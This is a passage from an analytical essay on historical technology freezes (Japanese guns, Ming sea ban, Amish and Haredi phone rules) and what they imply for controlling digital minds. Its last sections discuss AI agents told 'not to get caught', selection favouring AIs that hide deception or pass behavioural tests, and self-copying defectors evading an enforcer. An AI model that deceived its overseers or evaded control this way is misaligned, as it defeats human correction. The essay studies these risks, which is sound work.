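In *Do mobile phone numbers have politics?*, Ashuri, Shacham and Vidmann describe this as a socio-economic enforcement system that identifies people with unauthorised phones by tracking their numbers. The rabbis have to do little themselves, because schools and families do the checking in everyday life. Parents also have more to lose than they would from a fine, since the penalty falls on their children.

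But a kosher number identifies only one phone, and a parent who puts it on a school form can also carry a smartphone. The committee even approved a smartphone that couldn't make calls, so its owners needed a second phone to talk to people. The Forward's *Kosher Smart Phone Arrives as Ultra-Orthodox Tech Taboo Shifts* describes this device, the Mugan ("protected"), which had only vetted apps and apparently left out calling so that people would use it only for work and other essential purposes.

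A rough calculation suggests that many Haredim have both a kosher phone and another device. Israel had about 550,000 Haredi adults in 2022, based on Cahaner and Malach's population figures. If each of the 500,000 kosher phones belonged to a different adult, about nine in ten adults had one. That year 37 per cent of Haredim used WhatsApp, which a kosher phone cannot run, so more than a quarter must have had both. The true overlap could be smaller, because teenagers carry some of the kosher phones.

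### What the surveys measure

The longest series on Haredi internet use comes from the Social Survey of Israel's Central Bureau of Statistics. The Israel Democracy Institute, a research organisation in Jerusalem, publishes the share of people aged 20 and over who report using the internet, mostly as two-year averages.

| Years | Haredim | Other Jews |
|---|---|---|
| 2008–09 | 28% | 70% |
| 2010–11 | 38% | 76% |
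| 2012–13 | 43% | 78% |
| 2014–15 | 42% | 83% |
| 2016–17 | 43% | 88% |
| 2018–19 | 54% | 90% |
| 2020–21 | 66% | 94% |
| 2021–22 | 68% | 94% |
| 2023–24 | 69% | 94% |

Internet use among Haredim hardly changed between 2012 and 2017, while it kept growing among other Jews. Haredi use then rose by more than half in four years. The first 11 percentage points of that rise came before the Covid-19 pandemic, which writers often credit for the change because it moved work, schooling and public services online.

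*State of Haredi Society Annual Report 2025* (Regev and Miletzky, 2026) puts internet use at 39 per cent in 2014, 71 per cent in 2023 and 68 per cent in 2024, using the same survey. Regev and Miletzky think the fall in 2024 may reflect differences in sample size. They also note that since 2023 the question has excluded browsing on a smartphone. The 2023 and 2024 figures therefore leave out people who go online only by phone, and are a better guide to computer use than to phone use.

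Other surveys found higher figures. The Israel Internet Association reported in 2016 that 49 per cent of Haredim went online regularly and 21 per cent used smartphones, according to Israel National News. In the association's *Internet and The Ultra-Orthodox Community In Israel* (2022), a telephone survey of 795 people, around 80 per cent said they used the internet in their daily lives. Some respondents probably hide their internet use because their rabbis condemn it, so the official figures may be too low.

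Rule and practice differ most clearly over computers. Regev and Miletzky report that many Haredi schools require parents to declare that they have no computer at home. In 2024, 64 per cent of Haredi families had one. Not every school requires the declaration, but computers are so common that some parents are probably signing it falsely.

### The fight over keeping a number

For years, people who left a kosher plan had to give up their number. They had to tell everyone they knew, and the prefix of their new number showed that they had left. In 2022 Yoaz Hendel, Israel's communications minister from 2020 to 2022, ordered phone companies to let customers move a kosher number to any plan or company. The change was due to take effect on 31 July, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Hendel announces reform of ultra-Orthodox kosher phones market*. Hendel had already forbidden the committee to block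 welfare services and state institutions, The Jerusalem Post reported.

Hendel's plan would have let people use kosher numbers on smartphones. He told Israel National News that anyone who wanted the kosher service could keep it, for themselves and their children, and that "no one should be forced to do anything". *Haredi Society and the Internet* (Black, 2022) recounts that Haredi leaders nevertheless called the plan "a more serious threat than the Holocaust". The plan would have destroyed the means of enforcement, because schools could no longer have told from a number's prefix whether a phone was filtered.

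Both sides said they were defending choice. Hendel wanted people to be able to choose a phone without losing their number. His opponents wanted to be able to choose a community where everyone had a kosher phone, which is possible only if people can tell who has one. The committee also had commercial and political reasons to object. The Jerusalem Post reported that the reform would have allowed rival rabbinic committees with different standards, which would have weakened the existing committee's position.

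Before the reform began, Israel's High Court issued an interim order that postponed it by several months. JPPI's *High Court Snuffs Out Hope for Tech-Savvy Haredim* describes the order as "effectively killing it" because the government was leaving office. In January 2023 the next minister, Shlomo Karhi, promised to cancel the reform within days, according to Israel National News' *Yoaz Hendel hands over authority at the Communications Ministry*. The old arrangement was still operating in 2026. Cellular Israel's guide lists separate prefixes for kosher plans, and The Jerusalem Post reported that a phone company told Army Radio that year that the rabbinical committee decides which numbers to block "at its discretion".

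### Rulings on AI

An ordinary filter checks a web address against a list. This works badly with a chatbot, which can discuss both accounting and atheism at the same address and writes a new answer every time. Rabbis have responded in several ways.

Some ultra-Orthodox leaders have condemned AI altogether. Soon after ChatGPT appeared, more than a dozen rabbis of the Skver Hasidim, a dynasty based in New York State, prohibited the use of AI, the Jewish news agency JTA reported. According to the Israeli site NEWSru.co.il (2026), they called it a "window into heresy", and American Hasidim were still debating the matter in August 2026. In late May 2026, Aaron Teitelbaum, who leads one of the two branches of Satmar, the largest Hasidic group, declared that people who use AI are "descending directly into hell". Tikvah (2026) described this as a blanket condemnation.

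The Gur Hasidim, a large Israeli dynasty known for its strictness, banned AI with a narrow exception for work. *Gur Hasidim prohibit use of artificial intelligence* (Israel National News, 2026) reported in February that senior rabbis had absolutely forbidden any interaction with AI systems. *The Haredim's New, Liberal Friend* (Spiriton, 2026) gives more detailed rules, taken from a Haredi news outlet. Followers may not converse with an AI on their phones or use any program that allows free conversation, even to earn a living. They may make limited, filtered use of tools that produce technical output without conversation, under the guidance of an oversight centre.

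Israel National News reports that the Karlin-Stolin Hasidim's Committee for Media Guidance and Advice has banned teenagers from using AI on their own, but allows adults to use it briefly to find specific, necessary information.

Rabbi Elya Ber Wachtfogel, who heads a yeshiva in South Fallsburg, New York, summoned more than a dozen colleagues to Lakewood, New Jersey, on 4 January 2026. Louis Keene of The Forward writes that they planned a communal fast, at which rabbis would discourage the use of AI, and then technical steps such as a ban on using AI by text message. Spiriton, describing what seems to be the same meeting, mentions another worry about telephone numbers that let people question an AI from any phone, much as an Amish man had done from his flip phone. No Amish bishop can block such numbers. The Israeli committee can block them on kosher phones, but it has to find each new one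 first.

Even people allowed to go online are limited in what they may do there. At a rally in Tiberias in August 2026, Rabbi Reuven Elbaz, a member of the Council of Torah Sages, warned against AI. Rabbi Pinchas Erlanger told the audience that a permit to use filtered internet for work did not cover news, shopping or leisure, according to the news site Arutz 7 (2026). According to Regev and Miletzky, 39 per cent of Haredim already shop online.

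Spiriton's organisation, the investigative newsroom Shomrim, tested a strict filter at a public computer room in Bnei Brak, a largely Haredi city near Tel Aviv. The filter once allowed only email and government websites, but it now also allows chatbots, to which the filtering company adds its own instructions. Within a few minutes the chatbot was discussing theologies that deny God and encouraging a tester posing as a yeshiva student to join the army. The testers were trying to get round the filter, so an ordinary user might not have the same experience. A Haredi man of 32 told Spiriton that the stricter filters had made AI so bad for work that several of his friends had removed the filters altogether.

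### Failing, or working?

On one reading, the freeze is failing. The share of Haredi adults online has more than doubled since 2008, and the share of families with internet at home rose from 43 per cent in 2020 to 53 per cent in 2024. The same 32-year-old, a member of a very conservative Lithuanian community, recalled one of its main rabbis saying that they could no longer talk about banning the internet, only about how much of it to allow.

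The freeze can also be read as working, because Haredim who go online do much less there than other Jews. In 2024, 44 per cent of Haredim used the internet daily or almost daily, compared with 86 per cent of other Jews. The figures were 14 and 75 per cent for social networks and discussion groups, and 7 and 37 per cent for games. Regev and Miletzky attribute the lower use partly to filters and to computers placed where others can see the screen. The Israel Democracy Institute's *Two Thirds of Ultra-Orthodox Are Online* reports that in 2020, 13 per cent of Haredi respondents' children and teenagers used the internet, compared with 75 per cent among other Jews.

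Some of these differences are probably exaggerated. In the institute's 2020 figures, at least half of Haredi internet users used social networks, which is hard to reconcile with the later figure of 14 per cent unless that figure leaves out WhatsApp. Parents who fear for a child's school place also have a reason to understate what their children do. But the gap for children is probably too wide for under-reporting to explain.

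The two readings partly concern different rules. Most families no longer follow the ban on internet at home. The rule that keeps children offline seems to have held much better, at least until 2020, and it probably matters more to the community's future. The kosher phone has barely changed, but for owners who also have a smartphone, it mainly serves as proof of good standing.

Chatbots especially threaten the second reading, because a tool that someone needs for work can also answer questions she would never ask a rabbi. Binyamin Chuta, a Sephardic rabbi who strongly opposes AI, told Spiriton that two of his own daughters use it regularly, one in graphic design and the other in accounting. His main fear is that chatbots will weaken rabbinic authority, because they set out every opinion on a question of religious law and the user picks the easiest. Byron (2026) notes in *The Jewish Case Against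 AI* that the secular left, like the rabbis, sees AI as a threat to the social fabric. Malki, a 21-year-old woman who left a closed Hasidic community, told Spiriton that she already had internet access when she began using AI, but that it "wasn't the same thing". She started with questions about daily life and eventually asked how to tell her parents she was leaving. Although hers is a single case, it helps explain why the Gur rabbis were willing to permit technical tools but not conversation, even for work.

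## What the cases have in common and where they differ

The six freezes lasted from a few years to more than two centuries. The length of a freeze depends largely on whether one counts the years a rule was in force or the years most people obeyed it.

| Case | What it forbade | Enforcer | Duration on paper | Duration in practice | Who gained by breaking it | What ended it or is eroding it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
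| Guns in Tokugawa Japan | Unlicensed guns; shooting in quarrels | Shogunate, lords, villages | 1680s to 1870s (national licensing) | No freeze on ownership; about two centuries without gun warfare | Farmers with crops to protect; later, gangs | Rural disorder from the 1840s, then foreign rifles |
| Japan's closure | Travel abroad; trade outside approved routes | Shogunate | 1635 to 1866 for travel; 1639 to 1859 for trade | Nearly as long, with some smuggling | Smugglers; western lords | American and European warships |
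| Ming sea ban | Private voyages abroad | Court and coastal officials | At least 1371 to 1567 | The first 60 or 70 years, and again from the late 1540s | Merchants, coastal families and the officials who protected them | The court's own decision, after years of raids |
| Guilds and the ribbon loom in Germany | Looms that wove several ribbons at once | Emperor, local rulers, guilds | About 80 years from 1685 | Patchy throughout | Masters who could afford the loom | Foreign competition; rulers changed their minds |
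| Amish rules | Owning cars; grid power at home; in many districts, mobile phones | Congregations | Generations for cars and the grid, and still in force | The same for cars and the grid; brief for mobile phones | Business owners; teenagers | Outside customers; devices that are easy to hide |
| Haredi phone rules | Unfiltered phones; internet at home | Rabbinical committee, schools, families | Since the 2000s | Weak for adults; much stronger for children, at least until 2020 | People who need the internet for work | Second phones; jobs; chatbots |

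The guild row leaves out the gig mill, which shearers in the West of England kept out of general use for nearly two decades.

Some freezes may have lasted longer than others because no outside rival threatened them, because insiders had little to gain by breaking them, because their enforcers still wanted them, or because the people living under them agreed to them.

### Outside rivals

Japan's closure is the best evidence that outside rivals affect how long a freeze lasts. It lasted two centuries while no foreign power had both the ships to open Japan's ports and a strong reason to do so. The ban on trade ended six years after Commodore Perry arrived. The gig mill is a smaller example, since shearers in Wiltshire and Somerset stopped resisting it once Gloucester's mills were taking their work.

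The Amish are an exception, because their rules on cars and grid power have survived even though their carpenters compete with better-equipped firms around them.

Some rivals would prefer a freeze to continue. The Ming ban held back the Chinese competitors of the Portuguese at Macao, and German bans on the loom held back the competitors of Basel's ribbon-weavers.

A rival ends a freeze only if it can take away something the enforcer or the members cannot do without. Perry could have shelled Edo, and the Gloucester mills could put a shearer out of work. A competitor with a better saw can take an Amish carpenter's orders, but the carpenter can usually find other work and stay in his church.

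### What insiders could gain

A person profits from breaking a freeze when

g > pL,

where g is the gain, p the chance that the enforcer finds out and L the loss that follows. The Ming ban seems to support an explanation based on g alone. Smuggled silk probably sold abroad for several times its price in China, and the ban failed to stop the trade.

The margins on woollen cloth in Japan were large too, yet smuggling never came close to ending the closure. One reason may be that the market was so small that a single smuggled shipload would have lowered the price.

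For the Amish, cars and mobile phones differ mainly in the chance of detection. A car could be worth more to a builder than a phone, but it is much harder to hide. The Haredi committee's separate telephone numbers raise the chance of detection for the phone that a family lists on a school form, but not for a second phone kept in a drawer, which may be why so many people seem to have one.

Raising L has limits. A Ming merchant who already faced death for trading had little more to lose by raiding.

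The size of the gain therefore better explains who breaks a freeze than how long the freeze lasts. Even a modest gain will tempt many people if nobody can see what they are doing.

### The enforcer's interest

No freeze in the table changed most people's behaviour for long after its enforcer lost interest. The shogunate relaxed its rules on village guns soon after Tsunayoshi died. Officials at Guangzhou had less reason to keep foreign cargo out once they could charge duty on it.

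English craftsmen could no longer rely on judges and politicians for enforcement once these began to favour manufacturers. Desmet and Parente, writing on VoxEU, date this change to about half a century before the Luddites, the workers who broke into English factories two hundred years ago to smash spinning frames and power looms. The government sent 12,000 troops against the Luddites, and their movement ended six years after it began.

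This explanation can become circular if the only evidence that an enforcer had lost interest is that it stopped enforcing. Money provides some independent evidence, such as the Guangzhou duty and the guilds' payments to rulers, who needed that income less once they could raise general taxes.

But an enforcer's determination is not enough. The shogunate still wanted the ports closed in 1853. The Ming court made its greatest effort after 1550, and the worst raids of the dynasty followed. The Haredi committee fought hard in 2022 to keep its separate numbers, but by then two-thirds of Haredi adults were online.

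### Members' consent

Amish freezes depend on consent more than the others do. Members join as adults and vote on the rules, and anyone who dislikes the rules can leave before baptism without being shunned. These departures help maintain agreement because the people who object most are no longer there to argue for change.

Consent cannot explain Japan's closure, which lasted longer than any other freeze in the table. Nobody asked ordinary Japanese people whether they wanted to travel, and those who went abroad could not safely come home. Consent may explain more about the controls on village guns. Enomoto notes that villagers had less need to carry weapons once their lords dealt with outlaws and aggressive neighbours, so they got something in return for accepting controls.

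People's consent often depends on what others do. In December 2025 Australia became the first country to ban under-16s from major social media platforms. Four months later, Bursztyn, Duckworth and colleagues (*Understanding the Limits of Social Media Bans*, 2026) surveyed Australian teenagers and found that about 25 per cent of those aged 14 and 15 were complying. The teenagers said they would want two-thirds of their peers to comply before they did, and they thought those who complied were less popular. Two months later compliance had fallen to about 5 per cent.

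If these answers are accurate, the same rule could have succeeded or failed depending on how many people obeyed it at the start. With 80 per cent of their friends off the platforms, most teenagers would have had little reason to stay on. Haredi schools deliberately create that situation by checking what kind of phone a family has.

Consent therefore seems to matter most where the enforcer has no police and the forbidden thing is easy to hide. A government that controls the ports can maintain a ban for a long time without consent.

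### Dafoe's argument about competition

The political scientist Allan Dafoe has proposed a more general theory of what rivals do to a society that refuses a useful technology. His article "On Technological Determinism" (2015) addresses an old dispute about whether technology shapes society or people shape technology. Scholars who study one invention tend to find people arguing over it, changing it and sometimes rejecting it, while those who compare many societies over centuries tend to find that similar technologies spread almost everywhere. Dafoe thinks both sides can be right, because the answer depends mainly on the scale of analysis.

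He calls the mechanism behind the large-scale pattern military–economic adaptationism. Societies differ in the technologies they use and how they organise to use them, and some combinations produce more wealth or stronger armies. A society without such a combination falls behind its rivals, who may conquer it, take its trade or frighten it into copying them. Over time the advantageous technologies spread, even if nobody wanted the resulting way of life. Rulers still make choices, but competition limits which choices can last.

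Besides a large enough scale, the mechanism requires a technology that gives a real military or economic advantage, so the theory makes no prediction about styles of worship. There must also be rivals who are able and willing to exploit that advantage.

Japanese gun design stagnated only while neither a rival lord nor a foreign navy posed a serious threat, which fits Dafoe's theory well. Japan did not abandon guns, although that is the Japanese example writers on this subject usually cite.

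Japan opened mainly because of military pressure. Bernhofen and Brown's estimate suggests that the shogunate could bear the yearly loss from not trading. The shogunate gave way only when warships arrived. Economic competition between countries can evidently be too weak to end a freeze.

The length of the delay is harder to reconcile with the theory, because eight or nine generations lived under the closure. A defender of Dafoe could say that competition eventually ended the closure, but if that defense works for a delay of any length, no freeze could ever refute the theory.

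A prediction about the speed of adoption is easier to test. In *Technological Change and the International System*, Milner and Solstad argue that leaders promote new technology because they fear attack or coercion, and that they have more to fear when power is spread among many states than when a few dominate. As predicted, over the past two hundred years countries adopted technology faster when power was less concentrated, and the changes in concentration came before the changes in adoption.

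Japan's internal history follows the same pattern. Guns spread quickly among warring lords before 1600, changed little under a dominant shogunate, and improved rapidly when the domains began to compete again. Milner and Solstad's evidence has its own limits. Concentration is a feature of the whole international system, so all countries experience the same changes in it, and there can have been only a few large changes in two centuries.

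The Amish case is consistent with Dafoe's theory if the competitors in it are states. The Amish refuse plainly useful technologies and their numbers still grow quickly, but they are a small part of the United States, which has adopted those technologies and uses them to maintain an army. Dafoe's mechanism concerns wealth and military strength. Under American protection, a group can grow instead through large families and children who stay in the community.

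While the Amish are such a small minority, protecting their way of life places little burden on the United States. Haredim are already about one in seven Israelis. As their share of the population grows, Israel will depend more on their work, and its government may then pressure them to help the country compete with others.

### The problem of famous cases

These comparisons rest on well-known cases, and freezes usually become well known by lasting a long time or ending dramatically. Suppose rulers and guilds attempted 1,000 freezes, of which 100 lasted a century and 900 collapsed within a few years. If later writers remembered 50 of the long ones and 10 of the short ones, five-sixths of the known freezes would have lasted a century, compared with one-tenth of all freezes.

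Australia's social media ban has so far been a quick failure, and researchers happened to measure it. If apprentices in a medieval town had ignored a rule within six months of its adoption, there might be no record of it.

Bans that worked quietly are missing too, because they left nothing to write about. The shogunate's 1820 ban on air guns may be one, since the smith who built them had made only fourteen. Kelly's count in The Technium also leaves out most of what guilds did, because it includes bans by nations, cultures and religious groups but not by small localities.

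Six cases would be too few to establish a failure rate even if they were a random sample. If all six freezes had lasted a century, the true share of freezes that last that long could still be as low as about 61 per cent, by the usual 5 per cent standard in statistics (0.61⁶ ≈ 0.05).

Scholars have also built theories on famous cases before anyone had checked the facts. According to Enomoto, the arms-control researcher Michael Ashkenazi drew four lessons from Japan's supposed abandonment of guns: control violence separately from firearms, give local leaders a stake, make guns seem dishonourable and ensure that people feel safe. Another scholar, Kenki Adachi, argued that Japan gave up guns because the new rule drew on the samurai's existing reverence for the sword. Japan had not in fact given up guns. Kelly similarly says that China banned "exploration sailing ships" for three centuries, apparently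 confusing the end of Zheng He's voyages with the older ban on private voyages.

Mixed motives make it hard to judge whether even a well-documented freeze succeeded. *An anatomy of digital technology bans* argues that modern bans are rarely complete and also communicate authority and sovereignty. A government that issues a ban partly to show its authority may be satisfied even if many people break it. The same could be true of some of the many Ming orders that repeated the sea ban.

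### Technologies that were possible but not pursued

Research on technological restraint covers many more cases, though most of them are not freezes. Maas's essay on Verfassungsblog draws on a wider survey, for which Maas has collected about 160 candidate cases. Many still need investigation. The candidates include "death dust", a radiological weapon that the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union abandoned, and a Soviet computer network that a committee cancelled.

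Maas suggests that states hold back from a technology more easily when it needs a long, uncertain programme with no profit along the way, when a single institution controls the work, or when the public dislikes the technology. Silk smuggling and mobile phones had neither of the first two features, because they were profitable immediately and anyone with a boat or a little money could take part.

Reasons for restraint are often hard to establish. Maas attributes the decline of early electric cars in America partly to a belief that petrol cars were more masculine. But petrol cars could also travel farther than the electric cars of the time, so electric cars might have declined even without that belief.

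In a later essay, *No True Scotland*, Maas argues against dismissing evidence from premodern societies just because they were unlike modern ones. He points out that much of what they built has vanished, including enormous wooden towers near modern Peshawar that burned down after lightning strikes. This is a good reason to search more widely, but it does not solve the problem of motive, because a society that lacked a technology may never have thought of it.

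The research group AI Impacts uses a narrower definition in its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*, which looks for cases in which someone could have expected to profit substantially from a technology but held back because it might harm others. A guild that banned a loom to protect its own members' income would not qualify. By October 2023, AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* listed three cases the group had investigated and eleven plausible ones it had not.

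The three technologies are nuclear power, geoengineering (deliberately cooling the planet) and human challenge trials, in which researchers infect volunteers to test a vaccine. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* estimates that geoengineering could bring benefits of $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year at about a thousandth of the cost. Safety regulation made American nuclear plants about ten times as expensive to build. During the pandemic, regulators approved several Covid-19 vaccines before anyone carried out a challenge trial for one.

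Social norms backed by enforceable rules seem to have been especially effective in these cases. Regulators also had reason to be cautious, because people blame them for approving something harmful but seldom for rejecting something good. But norms can change suddenly. After the editor of a major climate journal broke the taboo on geoengineering research in 2006, the number of papers grew more than twentyfold within two years.

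The nuclear case suggests that a freeze can strengthen itself. Builders usually learn to make a technology more cheaply as they make more of it. When countries built fewer reactors after about 1970, they learned less, and nuclear power stayed expensive. A ban can therefore reduce what anyone would gain by breaking it, but only if it covers most of the places where the technology might improve. The shogunate had no influence over European gunmakers, and by the 1860s a lord could buy a far better gun abroad than his own smiths knew how to make.

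AI Impacts' main doubt about its own cases is whether anyone was really tempted. A benefit worth trillions to the world may be worth little to the company or government that would have to act. A Ming smuggler kept the profit on his silk, but nobody who cooled the climate could charge everyone who benefited. These cases are therefore weaker evidence about resisting strong temptation than the sums involved suggest.

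### What a fairer sample would look like

A fairer sample would include attempts to freeze technology or competition regardless of their outcome. For the ribbon loom, a researcher could list every town where someone asked for a ban, including those such as Leiden where the government refused, and record when the loom came into general use in each. Towns where nobody objected would provide a comparison. The researcher would need to date the laws separately from weavers' actual use of the loom.

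It should also include ongoing freezes, which Kelly left out of his chart, and count the years each has lasted so far.

Desmet and Parente's data on 55 Italian cities from the fourteenth to the nineteenth century come closer to this kind of sample because they include cities without guilds. They found that guilds were less likely in small and large cities than in medium-sized ones, as their theory of resistance predicts. But the data record only whether a city had a guild, not whether the guild opposed any machines.

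Amish districts may offer the best opportunity for comparison, because northern Indiana alone has more than 200 of them, each deciding separately about many of the same devices. A researcher could record which districts allowed mobile phones, and when, and then compare how many of their children joined the church ten years later. Districts that allow phones may already differ from the others in farming or seclusion, so the study would have to measure those too. Congregations almost never write their rules down, so someone would have to visit and ask about them.

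## What the cases show about stopping selection among digital minds

None of the six freezes covered everyone who could undermine it. Bostrom thinks controlling selection among digital minds would require a singleton, a worldwide power with no rivals beyond its reach. But freezes have also failed from within, because of smugglers, corrupt officials and rulers who lost interest, and a singleton could fail in the same ways.

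### Why a local freeze would not be enough

If selection favours minds that feel nothing, or that do nothing except work, one of two possible remedies Bostrom sees is to prevent such minds from arising. A society could check every copy against the original before running it, which would make copying errors extremely rare. But new kinds of mind could still appear when people combined mental modules, added abilities, or grew up and met new ideas. To rule that out, a society would have to forbid nearly all experiment and reorganisation, and Bostrom considers such a "fossilized world" undesirable in itself. A ban would also come too late, because some people alive today would happily upload themselves, make many copies and give up leisure if that helped them spread.

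The other remedy is to change which minds spread. A government could tax minds that hand their thinking over to hired modules and subsidise those that don't. This would be less wasteful than a ban because the modules could still do the work they do best.

Bostrom doubts that people who value conscious, playful minds could preserve them just by paying for them. More productive minds might rob the playful ones or buy laws that favour themselves, and the values of the people paying might drift. Each person would also be tempted to let others pay, since one contribution would make no noticeable difference.

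If only one country adopted the taxes and subsidies, it would fall behind rivals that cared only about output. A government that expected this might abandon the policy before losing anything, much as Leiden refused to ban the ribbon loom. Bostrom concludes that only a singleton could control evolution, since it would have no competitors.

Hendrycks describes similar pressure among companies. If one company tells its AI agent never to break the law and another tells its agent not to get caught, the second agent can do everything the first can and can also profit from crime. Companies will therefore tend to copy the second agent more. A careful developer cannot solve this problem alone, and an agent can contribute to it without bad intentions. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which draws heavily on Hendrycks's paper, gives the example of an AI that helps people build cleverer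 systems, as they asked, but leaves them with some loss of control because those systems are harder to understand.

A singleton may not be the only way to stop competition from deciding the future. Assadi's *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* lists three conditions that could each do so: a world government, strong agreements among independent powers, or a defensive advantage so great that each power can ignore its rivals. If competition would decide the future if none of them held, the chance that it will is at least the chance that none will hold. For example, if a world government has a 40 per cent chance, and each of the other conditions has a 40 per cent chance if those before it fail, the chance that none will hold is about 22 per cent (0.6³).

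Assadi's example of an agreement without a government is from Alanya, Turkey, where fishermen limited the number of licences and divided the sea into numbered spots. They drew lots for starting places and moved along by one spot each day. The fishermen enforced this themselves, which was possible because a boat in the wrong place is easy to see. A copy of a digital mind on a private computer is easier to hide, like a mobile phone in an Amish person's pocket.

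Tokugawa Japan had something like a defensive advantage for two centuries, because foreign navies could not easily threaten it. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill notes that past defensive advantages, such as castles and trenches, proved temporary. He thinks such an advantage could last indefinitely if technology stopped advancing, or if people settled other star systems that were very hard to conquer.

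### The historical examples these writers use

Most of these writers use historical examples, but few of the examples are attempts to freeze technology or competition. Bostrom mentions the Hutterites, an Anabaptist group whose women averaged nine children, to show that beliefs can affect how fast a population grows. Hendrycks discusses the rise and fall of web browsers.

Assadi's main case is the spread of farming. Early farmers were sicker and worse fed than hunter-gatherers, but farming could support more people on the same land, and larger groups tended to win fights over land. Over thousands of years, hunter-gatherers moved away, died or took up farming themselves. If this account is right, competition changed how nearly everyone lived, although few people would have chosen the result. The case supports the claim that selection can override what people want, but since nobody tried to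 stop farming worldwide, it doesn't show whether an enforcer could have succeeded.

MacAskill's examples are closer to freezes because they involve rulers who tried to keep an order in place. The crusade of 1209–29 against the Cathars, a Christian sect in southern France, killed about 200,000 of them, and the sect had disappeared from Europe by 1350. In England, Mary I burned Protestants, and a few years later Elizabeth I was executing Catholics. These cases are good evidence that powerful people often try to make their values permanent, but weaker evidence that the attempts last, since Mary's policy barely outlived her. MacAskill also cites the United States Constitution, which has helped liberal values survive for more than 250 years, although in modified form.

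### What a power without rivals would escape

Of the four explanations for why some freezes outlast others, a singleton would affect only one, by removing outside rivals. That is important because Japan's closure might have lasted much longer without foreign warships. According to Bostrom, a government of the whole Earth would not count as a singleton if independent space colonies were within reach.

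Bostrom thinks it more likely than not that a singleton will eventually form. He points to the long growth of political units from bands and chiefdoms to states and international organisations. Assadi describes one way one could form. The industrial revolution took Britain from about 1 per cent of world output to about 15 per cent. A similar acceleration in a country that already had 15 per cent might leave it with nearly all world output. If several countries accelerated at about the same time, none would gain such a lead.

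Some researchers are already considering what institutions might govern this transition. In January 2026 Forethought published a series of papers on an international project to build advanced AI, including one by MacAskill and Rose Hadshar on world government.

### An enforcer that does not change its mind

"AGI and Lock-in" (2022), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, explains how a worldwide power might keep its rules in force indefinitely. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do almost all human work better or more cheaply than people can. MacAskill summarises the argument for Forethought by imagining a dominant government that wants to preserve a constitution:

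1. It trains an AGI to understand the constitution and to have enforcing it as its goal.
2. It puts that AGI in charge of the country, or builds all police and military machines to obey the constitution.
3. It stores copies of the AGI in several places, so that no accident or attack is likely to destroy them all.
4. As the working copies learn, it reloads the original to check that their goals have not changed.

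MacAskill compares the last step to summoning the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to explain what the American Constitution means. Two countries could bind themselves to a treaty in a similar way if each could verify that the other's police and military AIs would obey it.

An AGI whose only goal was to enforce the rules would avoid some familiar failures. It could not be bribed, whereas Ming garrison commanders joined the smugglers they were supposed to stop. It also need not die, so its rules need not weaken the way Tsunayoshi's gun controls did soon after his death.

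The economist Bryan Caplan argued on Econlib (2005) that a totalitarian state needs successors who still believe in it, but that while freer countries exist, it must either expose those successors to outside influences or fall dangerously behind. He therefore sees the main dangers as technology that solves this succession problem and movement towards world government. A singleton with an AGI enforcer would combine the two.

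The proposal assumes that developers can give an AI a precise goal and confirm that the AI has kept it. Developers cannot do either reliably with present methods. Even an AI that enforced its rules faithfully would have to apply them to things the rule-makers had never imagined. When Amish districts accepted shared telephones, nobody had considered a chatbot that answers calls. Reloading an AGI from that time would reveal what the rule-makers thought about telephones, but they had no opinion on chatbots, so the AGI would have to make a new decision.

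The enforcer would also need to learn, because the minds it policed would eventually find ways around it if they improved and it did not. But learning from them might shift its goals. The stored original would then have to judge a successor much more capable than itself, and it is unclear whether it could.

MacAskill suggests that rulers who could design their subjects might not need to police them much, because the subjects could be made never to want to rebel. Amish people who dislike the rules can leave, but if a ruler designed the next generation, the people who might object would never exist. Everyone's agreement would then not be evidence of whether the rules were good.

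### Defectors that copy themselves

A successful Ming smuggler could expand by buying ships and hiring crews, but a digital defector with enough hardware could make ten thousand copies of itself overnight, each as skilled as the original.

Suppose that a forbidden kind of mind makes up one in a million of a population and leaves 10 per cent more copies in each generation than the others do. The ratio of forbidden to permitted minds grows by a factor of 1.1 per generation, so the forbidden kind reaches half the population after

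n = ln(1,000,000) / ln(1.1) ≈ 145 generations.

At 25 years a generation, as for humans, this takes about 3,600 years. At one day a generation, it takes less than five months. (If the 10 per cent advantage is a continuous growth rate, the answer is 138 generations, which is 3,450 years or 138 days.)

| Extra copies per generation | Generations to reach half | At 25 years each | At one day each |
|---|---|---|---|
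| 1 per cent | 1,388 | 34,700 years | 3.8 years |
| 10 per cent | 145 | 3,600 years | Under five months |
| 100 per cent | 20 | 500 years | 20 days |

With the 10 per cent advantage and daily generations, the forbidden kind would take 97 days to reach 1 per cent of the population. An enforcer who noticed it only then would have 48 days before it reached half. Making it rarer at the start would not help much, since even if it began at one in a billion, it would reach half only 72 days later.

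The calculation assumes that the advantage stays the same however common the forbidden kind becomes, and that copies inherit it. If the advantage came from filling a small market, it would shrink as the market filled up. The calculation also assumes a population large enough that the first few forbidden copies don't disappear by chance. A shortage of hardware would not necessarily make the calculation wrong, because one kind can replace another while the total population stays fixed.

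The most important assumption is that a new generation replaces the old one every day. If an enforcer limited copying to once a year, the same change would take 145 years instead of 145 days. The enforcer would not need to know which traits were dangerous, so limiting the rate of copying looks more practical than banning particular kinds of minds.

An enforcer wouldn't have to catch every defector. To cancel a 10 per cent advantage, it would need to delete about one in eleven of the forbidden copies in each generation, but it couldn't stop for long. Ming officials mostly tolerated private trade for about a century, and the court could still revive its ban in the 1540s. If digital minds produced a new generation every day, five months of tolerance could be too long for a ban to be revived.

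Deleting defectors that are caught would also favour those that are good at hiding. Hendrycks cites the anthropologist Christopher Boehm, who observed that societies have punished aggression and deceit for thousands of generations without getting rid of either. People with these tendencies often behave well when they expect punishment, and so survive to pass them on. Volkswagen similarly fitted cars with software that reduced their emissions only during official tests. Inspecting a mind's internal workings might expose a deceiver that passes every behavioural test, but Hendrycks warns that selection could then favour minds that sincerely believe their harmful plans are safe.

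Haredi parents with a second phone have learned to hide it, but they can pass on that skill only by teaching it, whereas a digital mind could pass on a similar skill every time it is copied.

Many of those who could defy a freeze imposed now would be hard to police. Companies, universities and private individuals already have capable open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, copy and alter. These files are much easier to hide than guns, and even a Japanese village counting its own guns could miss some.

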